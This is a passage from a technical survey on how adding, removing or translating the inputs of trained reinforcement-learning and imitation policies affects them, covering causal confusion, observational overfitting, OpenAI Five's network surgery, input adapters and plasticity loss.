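| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
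| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Anyone who chose between these policies by their error on held-out recordings, which is the usual check, would have picked the worse driver.

Simple statistics on the recordings don't expose the misleading input either. In MountainCar, the two inputs that determined the expert's action had 0.377 and 0.707 bits of mutual information with it, and the previous action had 0.654. De Haan and colleagues therefore find the right inputs by experiment. They train one network with random subsets of the inputs hidden and give it a list of which ones are hidden, so that it learns a policy for each of the 2ⁿ possible subsets of n inputs. They then run the policy with one subset per episode, record the return, and use linear regression to score how much each input contributes. Later episodes favour inputs with high scores. In an alternative version, an expert supplies the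 correct action in states where the policies for different subsets produce different actions.

On MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies identified the correct inputs within tens of episodes. Hiding inputs at random without the search afterwards helped much less. For images, the method first has to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers that describe separate features. The version with expert queries didn't work in the Atari games. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these experiments used simplified environments with a misleading input added by the researchers, and that the method needs access to the environment. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary the system's starting state instead of using expert queries or rewards. They prove that, under certain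 assumptions, their method never hides a real cause, but they tested it only on two small control problems.

### Observational overfitting

In reinforcement learning, an agent can also come to rely on details of its observations that change between training and use. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated this effect by keeping the states, actions, dynamics and rewards fixed and varying only the observation function. In the notation used here, their observations are

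E_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

The function f produces the part of the observation that stays the same in every level, such as the player's character and the monsters in a game. The function g_θ produces the part that differs between levels, such as the background, and h combines the two. The agent trains on a limited set of levels θ and then plays new ones. Any drop in its reward must come from the change in observations, because nothing else is different.

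In one experiment on a linear control problem, the level-specific inputs g_θ contained the full state but scrambled it differently in each level. With a single training level, the policy could take any share of its information from the stable inputs f and the rest from g_θ and do equally well on that level. With 100 stable inputs, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs, so four times as many would about double the gap.

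The game Sonic the Hedgehog is a less artificial case. Sonic has to run to the right, and the timer on the scoreboard advances as he does. An agent that saw only the scoreboard reached a training reward of 5,000, the same as one that saw the whole screen. When Song and colleagues blacked out the scoreboard during training, reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gains are modest but probably real.

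A battery sensor can act as a timer too. If every training run starts on a full battery and the person always walks the same route, the charge indicates how far along the route the robot is. The policy can then learn to slow down at 70% charge because the person stops at that point on the route. A policy that learns this will also slow down at 70% on other routes.

Song and colleagues found that wider and deeper networks had smaller gaps between training and test performance in several tasks, even though larger networks have more room to memorise.

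### Current policies that learn from demonstrations

Robot experiments show the same harm from inputs that engineers routinely add. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 centimetres high. Some versions of the policy received the arm's position along with the camera images.

| Inputs | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
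|---|---|---|---|
| Images and arm position | 30/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Images only | 30/30 | 30/30 | 17/30 |
| Images only, with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |

The policy had tied its movements to absolute heights. When the researchers shifted the reported height by the change in the table's height, the policy succeeded in all 60 trials at the new heights. Demonstrations at ten heights from 75 to 84 centimetres raised success to only 11.7%, though both test heights were outside that range. Removing the arm position from the inputs worked only if the policy's actions were movements relative to the hand's current position. With three other ways of expressing actions, success at new heights was zero.

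Extra cameras helped or harmed the policy depending on where they were. With a normal wrist camera and an overhead camera, the policy that received no arm position succeeded in 26.7% of trials when the pen holder had moved sideways. Using two wide-angle wrist cameras raised the success rate to 58.3%, and removing the overhead camera raised it to 100%. The wrist cameras move with the hand, so their images look much the same wherever the holder is, while the overhead image changes. But an input that looks redundant can still be a valuable backup. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, the arm needed its joint readings to cope with a faulty external camera.

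Past observations are a harder case because some tasks require them. *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026) gives the example of a robot that discovers an object's mass is off-centre while lifting it and needs to remember this for the next grasp. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise. These policies depended on their previous actions less than the experts did, whereas policies in older work tended to copy their previous actions. Adding history alone still hurt performance. On four physical tasks that required memory, policies without history succeeded in 15% of trials, and policies with it had near-zero success on three of the four. When training also required the policy to reconstruct its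 past actions, average success rose to 70%.

In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that remedy less effective on a different set of tasks, with an average success rate of 31.8% and 0% on a search through drawers. Policies given the plain history averaged 12.8%, against 14.4% for those given only the current observation. Adding the history lowered success on two tasks and raised it on two. Their own method keeps only a few past images that show important events, such as an opened drawer, and reached 53.6%.

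They also tested why history fails. In a simulated task where the robot types a password, they trained the network to predict how many buttons it had already pressed, which is what it needs to remember. Its accuracy improved on unseen expert recordings, but on the policy's own attempts it fell from 86% to 18%, and task success fell from 56% to 19%. The demonstrations contained too few histories with mistakes and corrections. On a task with mugs, plain history caught up with the selected images once there were enough demonstrations. This is good evidence that the data premise is the one that fails. Engineers may not be able to satisfy it, however, and *Workspace Models* (2026) describes plain history as infeasible for robots because it needs so much data.

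Changing the training data can also help, without removing any inputs. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf in one of two ways, and each way usually went with a particular background colour in the demonstrations. The robot succeeded in 44% of trials. After the researchers rebalanced the demonstrations, it succeeded in 84% with the same inputs.

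For self-driving cars, the suspect input is ego status, meaning the car's own speed and similar readings. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes how planners without cameras achieved competitive scores using only ego status and a navigation command, on tests that compared the planned path with a human driver's. Ego status alone is no longer competitive on a newer benchmark, which removes scenes that a car can handle by holding its speed. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) keeps the input but processes it separately from the scene, and reports that the planner relies on it less. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still calls such shortcuts an open challenge. This work shows that planners rely on ego status, but it is weaker evidence that they would drive better without it.

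### How much carries over to reinforcement learning

The previous-action problem arises because the policy learns from situations that someone else's actions produced. An agent that learns by trial and error experiences the results of its own habits, and one that only repeats itself earns little reward. De Haan and colleagues found some direct evidence for this when they trained imitators on Hopper with GAIL, a method in which the imitator acts in the environment during training. They found no significant difference between versions with and without the previous action, though GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes. Sobol Mark and colleagues also note that reinforcement learning agents routinely use memory, while most successful robot imitators do not.

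Trial and error does not similarly protect an agent from relying on the timer in Sonic, because the timer remains a reliable cue on the training levels however often the agent replays them.

Few recent reinforcement learning studies have directly tested added inputs, and their results are mixed. *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices* (2025) trained 110 agents to inspect a spacecraft. Extra sensors generally helped, but adding a count of the points inspected so far slowed learning and produced worse policies. One extra number hardly enlarges the search, so the cause was probably something else. *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025) found a benefit from additional observations on a physical system. In *Success in Humanoid Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observation* (2025), an agent without mass readings and another without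 force readings each outperformed a standard algorithm that had every input, but both also used a different learning method, so the comparison is weak evidence of the inputs' effect.

How engineers retrain the policy therefore matters as much as which input they add. The imitation results apply almost directly if engineers save time by training on old recordings or having the new policy copy the old one, but they predict the outcome poorly if the robot practises with its new battery sensor on varied routes and at varied charge levels.

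## Keeping the trained weights when inputs are added or removed

That practice can begin from the weights the robot already has. The engineers only need to add a third weight for the battery, with a starting value that leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged. Zero is such a value:

action = tanh(2 × 0.4 + 1 × (−0.2) + 0 × 0.9) = tanh(0.6) ≈ 0.54

The same step works for a network of any size. Let x be the old inputs, x_new the added ones, and W the first layer's weight matrix. The engineers extend W to [W 0] by appending a column of zeros for each new input. The first layer then computes

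[W 0] (x, x_new) = Wx + 0 · x_new = Wx

Every later layer receives the same numbers as before, so the action is also the same.

The old and new policies are different functions, because one accepts two numbers and the other three. They agree on what to do in each state of the world, a condition that Berner and colleagues write as

π_new(E_new(s)) = π_old(E_old(s)) for every state s

"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses the term "surgery" for editing a trained network so that it accepts a new input layout and keeps its skill. OpenAI needed surgery because the inputs to OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 system, kept changing during training.

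A weight of zero can still learn. Suppose that at some training step the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, rises by 0.2 for each unit added to the sum inside the tanh. The battery weight multiplies a reading of 0.9, so the loss rises by 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for each unit added to that weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to

0 − 0.1 × 0.18 = −0.018

The same update changes the distance weight from 2 to 1.992 and the closing-speed weight from 1 to 1.004, and the action falls from 0.54 to about 0.52. The size of the battery weight's first step depends on the battery reading and the error, not on the weight's starting value of zero.

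Whether the weight becomes useful depends on the training data. If the battery reading stays near 0.9 throughout training, its weight adds a nearly constant offset to every action. Normalising the reading to a mean of zero largely prevents this, because the training updates to the weight then cancel unless the charge is related to the robot's errors.

The critic needs the same extension as the policy. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid whose inputs grew from 253 to 274 when it had to follow reference motions with its legs, and gave the new inputs zero weights in both networks. The extended policy reproduced the old one's actions to within 0.00001. The critic's estimates also carried over, so they provided the same basis for evaluating actions in training just before and just after the change.

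The equation has two easily overlooked exceptions. The first is that in computer arithmetic, zero times infinity gives an invalid value that spreads through every later calculation, as Khemais (2026) notes in *Exact Network Surgery*, in a proof about inserting new layers. A battery driver that sends an infinite or invalid reading can therefore disable the whole policy, even though the battery's weight is zero. The second is a network that begins with layer normalisation, which rescales all the inputs of an observation together. It turns (0.4, −0.2) into (1, −1), but (0.4, −0.2, 0.9) into roughly (0.07, −1.26, 1.19). Adding the battery reading therefore changes the other two inputs before they reach any weight. This does not happen if the normalisation comes after the first layer.

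### New inputs and new units

Engineers sometimes also enlarge the network's inner layers to give it more capacity to use the new information. A new unit in these layers can't learn if all its weights start at zero. The unit has incoming weights u and an outgoing weight v. It computes h = tanh(u · x) and passes v × h to the next layer. If u and v are both zero, then h is zero, so changing v doesn't affect the loss. Changing u doesn't affect it either, because v multiplies the result by zero. Khemais proves the same for whole blocks of layers, and in a test the gradients stayed at exactly zero for all 600 training steps.

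The remedy is to set a new unit's outgoing weights to zero and its incoming weights to random values. The unit still contributes nothing at first, but its outgoing weights can change at the first update and its incoming weights at the second. Berner and colleagues did this in OpenAI Five's ordinary layers, and *NORACL* (2026) does it in a network that adds units as it learns new tasks.

Random incoming weights also prevent symmetry between units. Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical and together compute no more than one unit could. A new input avoids this problem because it connects to existing units that already differ from one another, so its weights receive different updates.

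Recurrent layers are harder to enlarge because each unit's output returns as an input to the whole layer at the next step. On 26 August 2018, the OpenAI Five team doubled the network's LSTM, a type of recurrent layer, from 2,048 to 4,096 units. According to Berner and colleagues, random weights of normal size would have disturbed the old units through this loop, and zeros would have left the new units symmetrical. The team used small random weights, experimenting to find the largest scale that did not noticeably lower the agent's TrueSkill, a rating calculated from match results.

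They also write that the loop made an exact solution impossible, which seems too strong for a standard LSTM. One could use random weights for the connections into the new units, and zeros for the connections from the new units to the old ones and to the next layer. The old units would then compute exactly what they did before, while the new ones would differ from each other. Small random weights evidently worked well enough in practice.

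### Ten months of changes to OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five trained from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. Its developers changed the network for three reasons: they improved the training setup as they learned more, they supported more of the game over time, and the game's publisher released new versions. The log of successful surgeries has fifteen dated entries after the start, and ten of them name a change in the observations directly. These are the main ones:

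| Date | Change | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2018 | Training starts | 43.4 |
| 18 August | "Cheating" observations removed | 43.8 |
| 26 August | LSTM doubled | 156.7 |
| 3 October | Timing of the return of Roshan, a powerful monster | 156.8 |
| 19 October | Shop stock added, obsolete inputs removed | 156.3 |
| 24 October | Timers for neutral creatures and runes | 156.3 |
| 7 November | Delay after swapping items added, obsolete inputs removed | 156.2 |
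| 10 December | Temporary effects on units other than heroes | 157.4 |
| 14 December | Lines of sight, the hero's next purchase, new actions | 157.7 |
| 20 December | Game version 7.20, number of empty inventory slots | 157.7 |
| 23 January 2019 | More detail on area effects and their duration | 158.5 |
| 5 April | Game version 7.21 | 158.5 |

The input for Roshan added 16 parameters to OpenAI Five's network of 157 million. The last upgrade came eight days before OpenAI Five beat the world champions, far too late to train a new agent.

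Sources differ on the number of surgeries. Berner and colleagues report "over twenty", not counting many failed attempts. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019) give 20 in the text of *Neural Network Surgery with Sets* and 18 in a graph caption. Several entries in the log combine more than one change, which may explain part of the difference.

The team paused learning after each edit until Adam's running averages had adjusted. Adam divides each correction by the typical size of recent ones. When the averages are empty, the first correction is compared only with itself, so every weight moves by about the full learning rate, however small its gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, our robot's weights would change from (2, 1, 0) to (1.9, 1.1, −0.1), and the action would fall from 0.54 to 0.42 instead of to 0.52. Real learning rates are much smaller than 0.1, but a large network has millions of weights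 that all move at once. The pause also gave the games time to settle, so that training resumed on typical data.

Bora instead discarded Adam's averages and relied on a rule that lowers the learning rate when an update changes the policy too much. This is simpler, but the robot's old weights still undergo some unnecessary updates before the rule lowers the rate.

A restart can lose other parts of the training state too. Bora's humanoid practised at speeds that rose as it improved, but the file with its weights didn't record the current speed. When one stage of training ended at 1.7 metres per second, the next restarted at 1.0 and stayed there for 2,000 iterations. An engineer could easily mistake the resulting loss of skill at high speed for damage from editing the weights. The file does contain the amount of random exploration, which some training setups store as a logarithm and others store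 directly.

New actions had to be introduced more slowly than new inputs. A fixed script had controlled OpenAI Five's "buyback" action, which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero. When the network took over the action all at once, it used buyback less well than the script had. The agent then adapted its whole strategy to games in which both teams misused buyback, and its overall skill dropped. OpenAI therefore slowly raised the share of training games with such changes from 0% to 100%. If the agent's rating fell, they went back and tried again more slowly. New game versions were often easier to introduce, because the old policy played well enough in them to adapt smoothly.

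The same method could work when a new input replaces an old one. For example, a robot's engineers could run both sensors for a while and use the new one in a growing share of the training runs. The method is unnecessary when an input is added without replacing another and its weights start at zero, because the new input then has no effect on the policy's output at first.

### Inputs that disappear

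Engineers can correct exactly for some changes by editing the columns of W. If two inputs swap places, engineers swap the corresponding columns. If the distance error arrives in centimetres, they change its weight to 0.02, and 0.02 × 40 gives the same 0.8 as before.

Unlike adding an input, removing one can be corrected for exactly only if the remaining inputs supply the same information. Suppose our robot had two identical rangefinders, and training had divided the distance weight of 2 between them as 1.2 and 0.8. If the second fails and the engineers just delete its weight, the robot reacts too weakly, with an action of tanh(1.2 × 0.4 − 0.2) ≈ 0.27 instead of 0.54. Adding the lost 0.8 to the other weight restores the original action. No such edit can replace a lost closing-speed input, because a single distance reading doesn't contain the speed.

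The controller in *Runtime-Incremental Transformer for Reinforcement-Learning-Based Adaptive Control* (2026) has the same asymmetry inside its network. Adding an attention head, a component that combines information, does not change the output because the head's output weights start at zero, but removing a trained head abruptly changes the output by the amount that head was contributing.

Berner and colleagues required the new policy to match the old one, which ruled out most removals, so OpenAI Five kept receiving some obsolete inputs, fixed at constant values. The log records two removals of obsolete inputs, which reduced the parameter count by about 525,000 and 66,000. Engineers can remove an input that has long been constant without any loss by multiplying its value by its weight in each unit and adding the result to that unit's bias, the constant the unit adds to its sum. OpenAI's work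 on solving a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand avoided the restriction on removals by training new networks to imitate old ones.

Inputs left in place as constants can still cause trouble. The team experimented with "team spirit", a setting that determines how much each hero shares in its teammates' rewards, and gave the network 128 learned numbers that described the current setting. When these experiments ended, they left the numbers in place as constants. Much later, while debugging a failed surgery, they found that replacing all 128 with zero made the agent win about 55% of its games against the unmodified version. Random changes to the numbers always made it worse. Berner and colleagues do not know why zero was special. They suspect that training had not found the improvement because it barely affected the reward, which also counted things other than winning.

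### What surgery saved

Once the inputs and the code were final, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch. Training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second). That was roughly 20% of the approximately 770 petaflop/s-days OpenAI Five had used by the championship match. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped training.

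Berner and colleagues use Rerun to estimate how much time surgery saved. Training from scratch twenty times, at two months each, would have taken 40 months, while the project took 10. They call this comparison naive, since a team that had to start over each time would have made fewer changes. It also assumes that every version needed an agent at full strength, though a weaker agent would have been enough to test some changes. Many changes could also have been combined in one restart.

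Rerun took less compute, but the team could not have started with it, because it relied on inputs, code and training settings developed over the previous ten months. Some of the inputs mattered only at a high level of play, so the team needed a strong agent to test whether they helped. With surgery, it always had one.

The 98% also doesn't measure how much damage surgery does, because the two runs differed in other ways. Rerun had a simpler schedule of training settings and played only the final version of the game. OpenAI Five had spent its first weeks in a much smaller network, and its developers had adjusted its settings by hand throughout, sometimes under time pressure. Each approach also had only one full run. The result does show that an agent can keep its skill through every edit and still end up far below what a fresh network would achieve.

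Starting with everything at once also had a disadvantage. In Rerun, Divine Rapier, an item that heroes drop when they die, caused the agents' skill to keep falling. The original run introduced the item only after the heroes had learned to share all their rewards, and it did not have this problem. Berner and colleagues suggest that the item made individual rewards too erratic for the critic to predict.

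The most sensible comparison for other projects is probably between 40 months and 12, where the 12 consists of ten months of surgery while the layout keeps changing, followed by two months of training from scratch once it has settled. OpenAI roughly followed the 12-month approach. If a robot gains one sensor after release, surgery gives its owners a working policy on the first day, and they can then decide whether training a new one is worthwhile.

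### Finding the weights that belong to each input

In our robot it is obvious which weight belongs to which input. It was less obvious in OpenAI Five, whose many inputs passed through separate parts of the network before they met in the LSTM. Raiman and colleagues developed a method that finds the right weights automatically. It requires an ordered list of input names for both the old and the new version. The method works out which weights each input interacts with in each version, then compares the results to find weights it can copy, weights it must move and places that need new weights.

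One way to build the map is to set a single input to 1 and all others to 0, run the network, and check which first-layer weights receive a non-zero gradient. With the input (1, 0), for example, only our robot's distance weight receives one. This method can miss connections when a unit is saturated or when the network keeps only the largest of several values. With ordinary random weights, it found only 49.42% of the connections. To find them all, Raiman and colleagues had to use positive weights and replace each maximum with an average while making the map.

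The other way replaces the network's arithmetic with operations on sets. The program labels each input with its name. When an input reaches a weight, the program adds the input's label to that weight's list, and when two signals combine, it merges their labels. It can trace all inputs in one pass, and saturation doesn't interfere with the tracing.

Raiman and colleagues tested both versions of the method on the network that had beaten the world champions, after adding 12 new inputs per hero. Each version found every connection and transferred 98.68% of the parameters, leaving about two million that were not transferred. The gradient version took about 908 seconds on an ordinary processor, and the set version took about 38. The 98.68% is a share of parameters and doesn't show how much of its skill the agent kept.

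Neither version can trace individual inputs past the first fully connected layer, which mixes them all, but both can still trace groups that the network processes separately, such as allied and enemy units. The map also depends on correct names. If "distance" changes from metres to centimetres but keeps its name, the program copies the old weight and the robot's controller saturates. Raiman and colleagues leave open how to continue training afterwards without scrambling the transferred weights.

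### Controlled tests

OpenAI Five was a single project in which many things changed at once, but Bonnici and colleagues tested the same kind of transfer under controlled conditions. They used small recurrent networks that had to compute an output from two streams of synthetic data. They varied how much the two inputs overlapped, how much each contributed to the correct answer, how predictable they were, and how complicated the task was. For every combination, they ran 1,000 repetitions, each with a new task.

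To simulate an added input, they trained a network on one stream for 1,000 iterations, extended its weights with zeros, and trained it on both streams for another 1,000. To simulate a removal, they started with both streams, deleted the surplus weights, and continued training on one. They compared each result with a randomly initialized network that had the same inputs.

On average, the transferred networks had lower errors than the new ones over the next 1,000 iterations. In one typical run with a useful and partly redundant new input, the transferred network's error averaged about a quarter of the new network's. Transfer helped even when the original input was irrelevant to the task. Bonnici and colleagues suggest that the network had learned something about the structure of the data or had learned to ignore the irrelevant input.

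The short-term results were less favourable. A useful new input improved performance almost immediately, but a useless or duplicate one made it worse for a while. The zeros leave the first output unchanged, so this decline must come from later updates. After a removal, errors usually rose at first. If the missing input was important and the other input couldn't replace it, neither the transferred network nor the new one solved the task, and transfer made little difference. In one such run, the transferred network's error jumped about twentyfold, and its average error afterwards was only about 10% lower than the new network's.

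Removing an input usually did less harm if the input was redundant. The exception was when the remaining input had always contained everything the task required. In that case, losing an exact copy of it did more harm than losing an unrelated input. This may be because, as with the two rangefinders, a network with two copies can divide its weight between them, while a network with one useful and one irrelevant input learns to rely on the useful one alone.

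This experiment used supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, because the network was given the correct answers. Its outputs didn't affect its next inputs, and it didn't have to learn which of many past actions had earned a reward. A short-term rise in error is harmless in such a test, but it could make a robot fall, and the data from its falls would then enter its training. The experiment therefore supports keeping the weights but doesn't show that a robot would recover as easily.

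Barg, Veith and Hammer (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did use reinforcement learning. They trained a simulated humanoid with Soft Actor-Critic, then removed the sensors and motors of its arms. Its inputs fell from 367 to 270 and its actions from 17 to 11, so this was more than a change of observation space. They measured how many steps a new agent needed to reach a return of 4,900, on average over three runs:

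| What the new agent kept | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 266,980 |
| The hidden layers | 256,923 |
| The hidden layers, frozen | 150,745 |
| All layers, with new layers before and after them | 164,805 |
| All layers, frozen, with new layers before and after them | Never reached 4,900 |

Copying only the hidden layers made no significant difference (p = 0.82). Barg and colleagues think that training quickly overwrote them, which is plausible because the new input layer was random and fed them noise. Freezing the copied layers, so that only the input and output layers could change, reduced the number of steps by 44% (p = 0.015). Keeping everything and adding new layers reduced it by 38% (p = 0.012). Barg and colleagues attribute the failure in the last row to the network adapting too much to the old body, but did not test this.

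Three runs per method are few, and Barg and colleagues chose the 4,900 threshold by looking at the baseline results. More importantly, none of the methods was surgery of the kind used on OpenAI Five. The agents that kept only the hidden layers received a new input layer, although the sensors in the legs and body still measured the same things. The obvious comparison would have been to delete the input layer's columns for the arms and keep the other 270. Without that comparison, the study is mainly evidence against discarding the input layer and letting everything else train at once.

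### Why continued networks stop improving

OpenAI Five stopped improving at a level that Rerun easily exceeded. One possible cause is loss of plasticity, where a network becomes less able to learn from new data the longer it trains. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) link it to plateaus like this one and to poor exploration in their survey, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

An experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) isolates the effect. The researchers saved a series of policies from an agent learning the Atari game Up n Down, and trained a network to predict the returns of each policy in turn. The network took longer and longer to learn each task, even though the tasks were closely related. Resetting its weights to random values before every task prevented this slowdown. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*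 (2024) finds persistent plasticity loss in methods that learn only from fresh experience, across several network designs and kinds of change. OpenAI Five was trained with a method of this type.

There is no single accepted mechanism for plasticity loss. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) tests several proposed causes and finds that none explains every case, though the shape of the loss around the trained weights seems crucial. It also finds that plasticity loss is most consistent when the relationship between inputs and correct outputs changes, so that the network has to overwrite what it learned. If this also applies to changes in the observation layout, adding a battery level with zero weights should be relatively harmless because the old relationships still hold, while removing the closing speed should be worse.

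*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) discusses weight growth as another contributor to the loss of ability to learn. Weights tend to grow during training, so an update of the same size changes the network less. For example, a step of 0.01 is 1% of a weight of 1, but only 0.1% of a weight of 10. Raising the learning rate again can restore some of the lost ability. This may be relevant to OpenAI Five, whose learning rate sometimes fell to a fifth of the lowest value that Rerun used. But a higher rate also changes the old behaviour faster, and surgery was meant to preserve that behaviour.

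Other remedies have similar drawbacks. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) lists resetting units that the network hardly uses, adding new parameters, adjusting the optimiser and adding normalisation layers. Resetting a unit is safe only if the policy doesn't depend on it, and adding a normalisation layer changes a trained network's outputs. Adding parameters is the most compatible with surgery. As Bora points out, plasticity injection adds a new network whose output is exactly zero at first, much like a new input with zero weights.

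Changing the inputs slowly may also help. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that networks can keep their plasticity when tasks change gradually, and that blending old and new inputs and outputs reduces the loss of plasticity after an abrupt change. This is another reason to phase in a replacement sensor, as the OpenAI team did with new actions.

Remedies for plasticity loss do not work in every setting. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained Soft Actor-Critic agents on three simulated control tasks with different amounts of noise in their observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder tasks, and helped more as the observations became noisier. But combining resets with layer normalisation was worse than resets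 alone at every level of observation noise. In the most difficult settings, the main problem was instead that the critic's learning, which relies partly on its own estimates, became unstable.

A plateau after surgery is therefore not enough to diagnose lost plasticity, and Berner and colleagues did not measure plasticity in OpenAI Five. Engineers can check for its loss with a version of the Up n Down experiment, in which they train the old critic and a fresh one on the same recorded returns and observations, using the new observation layout, and compare how quickly their errors fall. If the fresh critic overtakes the old one, the old weights now hinder further learning, even if the policy trained with them still controls the robot well.

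## Translating new inputs into the format the old policy expects

Engineers can also leave a good policy exactly as it is and put a conversion in front of it. An input adapter is a function f that takes the new observation and returns one in the old format. The robot then acts with

action = π(f(o_new))

where π is the old policy with all its weights frozen. If the robot's distance error and closing speed start to arrive in centimetres, the adapter divides both by 100:

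f(40, −20) = (0.4, −0.2)

The policy then returns 0.54 as before. The adapter should run before the normaliser so that the old means and standard deviations stay correct.

If an adapter only multiplies the observation o by a matrix M, surgery on the policy can achieve the same result by replacing the first layer's weights W with WM, because W(Mo) = (WM)o. A separate adapter is more useful when no matrix can express the conversion, as with a switch from polar to Cartesian coordinates, or when nobody can edit the policy because a supplier delivered it as a sealed file.

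An adapter can also have a memory. Suppose the closing-speed sensor fails. The adapter can store the previous distance error and estimate the speed from the change. If the error was 0.42 metres a tenth of a second ago and is 0.40 now, the estimate is

(0.40 − 0.42) / 0.1 = −0.2

The action is 0.54 again. The robot, which swung back and forth when the speed slot held a zero, now settles one metre away.

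Calculating speed from the difference between two distance readings makes the input noisier. If each reading can be off by one centimetre, the difference can be off by two, and the speed by 0.2 metres per second, which is as large as the speed itself. The action could then be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.68. Comparing readings half a second apart cuts the largest speed error from noise to 0.04 metres per second, but gives the average speed over that half second. For a robot accelerating at 0.54 metres per second squared, that average is about 0.14 metres per second below the current speed.

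### When a translation exists

An exact adapter exists if the new observation determines the old one. For every pair of states s₁ and s₂, this must hold:

if E_new(s₁) = E_new(s₂), then E_old(s₁) = E_old(s₂)

No function can recover the old observations from the new sensor readings if two states that used to produce different observations now produce the same reading. For example, if the old observation included the rate at which a gap was changing, a single distance reading of 0.4 metres isn't enough to recover it, because the gap may be closing or widening. Two successive readings are enough to estimate it.

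Remembering past readings doesn't always let the adapter reconstruct a missing one. If the rangefinder fails but the speed sensor still works, the adapter can start from the last known distance and estimate the current one by adding up speed over time. A constant speed error of 0.01 metres per second then puts the estimate off by 0.6 metres after a minute. If the robot restarts without a known distance, the adapter can't work it out from speed readings alone.

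The condition is stricter than necessary, since the robot only needs the right action. The old policy outputs tanh(0.6) for both (0.4, −0.2) and (0.3, 0), so an adapter that confuses these two observations does no immediate harm.

When the new inputs don't fully determine the old ones, an adapter trained to minimise squared error learns to output the average of the possible values, which can be a bad estimate. Suppose a new sensor measures how far the robot is from its correct position but not in which direction. A reading of 0.4 could mean 0.4 or −0.4. If both are equally likely, the adapter outputs zero, and a robot at rest would stay 0.4 away from its correct position in either case.

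A frozen policy also gains nothing from information that the old format has no place for. An adapter for the battery sensor has to drop the new reading:

f(0.4, −0.2, 0.9) = (0.4, −0.2)

The robot therefore behaves the same at 90% battery charge and at 5%. A more precise rangefinder, by contrast, would help because it measures a quantity that the policy already uses. An engineer could make the adapter report a smaller distance error when the battery is low, so that the robot drives more gently. But the adapter would then do more than translate inputs, and engineers would have to train and test it as part of the policy.

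### Mappings written by hand

When only the units change, the adapter is one line of code. Earlier work on transfer shows what people have to decide when it is less obvious how the new inputs correspond to the old ones.

Taylor, Stone and Liu (2007), in *Transfer Learning via Inter-Task Mappings for Temporal Difference Learning*, studied Keepaway, a simulated soccer game in which one team, the keepers, tries to keep the ball from the other, the takers. With three keepers and two takers, the learner receives 13 numbers based on the distances and angles between the players. To move to a related task with different inputs, a person writes down the most similar old input for each new one:

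χ(x_i,new) = x_j,old

A second table does the same for actions. For example, if the new game has an extra keeper, the distance to that player could correspond to the distance to one of the original keepers. Taylor and colleagues take these tables as given and leave learning them to future work.

Such a table cannot serve as an adapter on its own, because it can assign several new inputs to the same old one, while an adapter must put exactly one value in each old slot. If the table assigns two keepers to one slot, the adapter has to choose one of their distances or combine them. Taylor and colleagues avoid this choice because they do not run the old policy. They use the table to convert the old action-value function, which estimates the return from taking each action in each state, into a starting point for further learning.

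This is closer to surgery, except that a new input starts with the weight of a similar old input instead of zero. That makes sense for an extra player but would be a mistake for a battery level, which resembles no old input. Copying the distance error's weight to the battery level would make the action jump to tanh(0.6 + 2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.98.

The converted function sped up learning considerably with three kinds of function approximator, including a neural network. Taylor and colleagues measured how long the learner took to reach a chosen level of performance, and in a stricter measure they added the time spent on the old task. They concede that the converted function may be no better than random actions at first, and argue that it is often infeasible to perform well from the start. A poor start is acceptable in simulated soccer, but a robot already in service needs to perform well from the start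 more than anything else.

The method is also limited to learners that estimate values, as Taylor, Whiteson and Stone point out in *Transfer via Inter-Task Mappings in Policy Search Reinforcement Learning*. They extend the mappings to methods that search for a policy directly.

Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto (2012), in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features*, start from what the tasks have in common. Their example is a robot that looks for a warm object in two buildings. If it represents each building as its own map, the places on the two maps are unrelated, so nothing it learns in one building carries over to the other. But the robot has the same temperature gauge in both, so it can learn that a high reading means the object is near.

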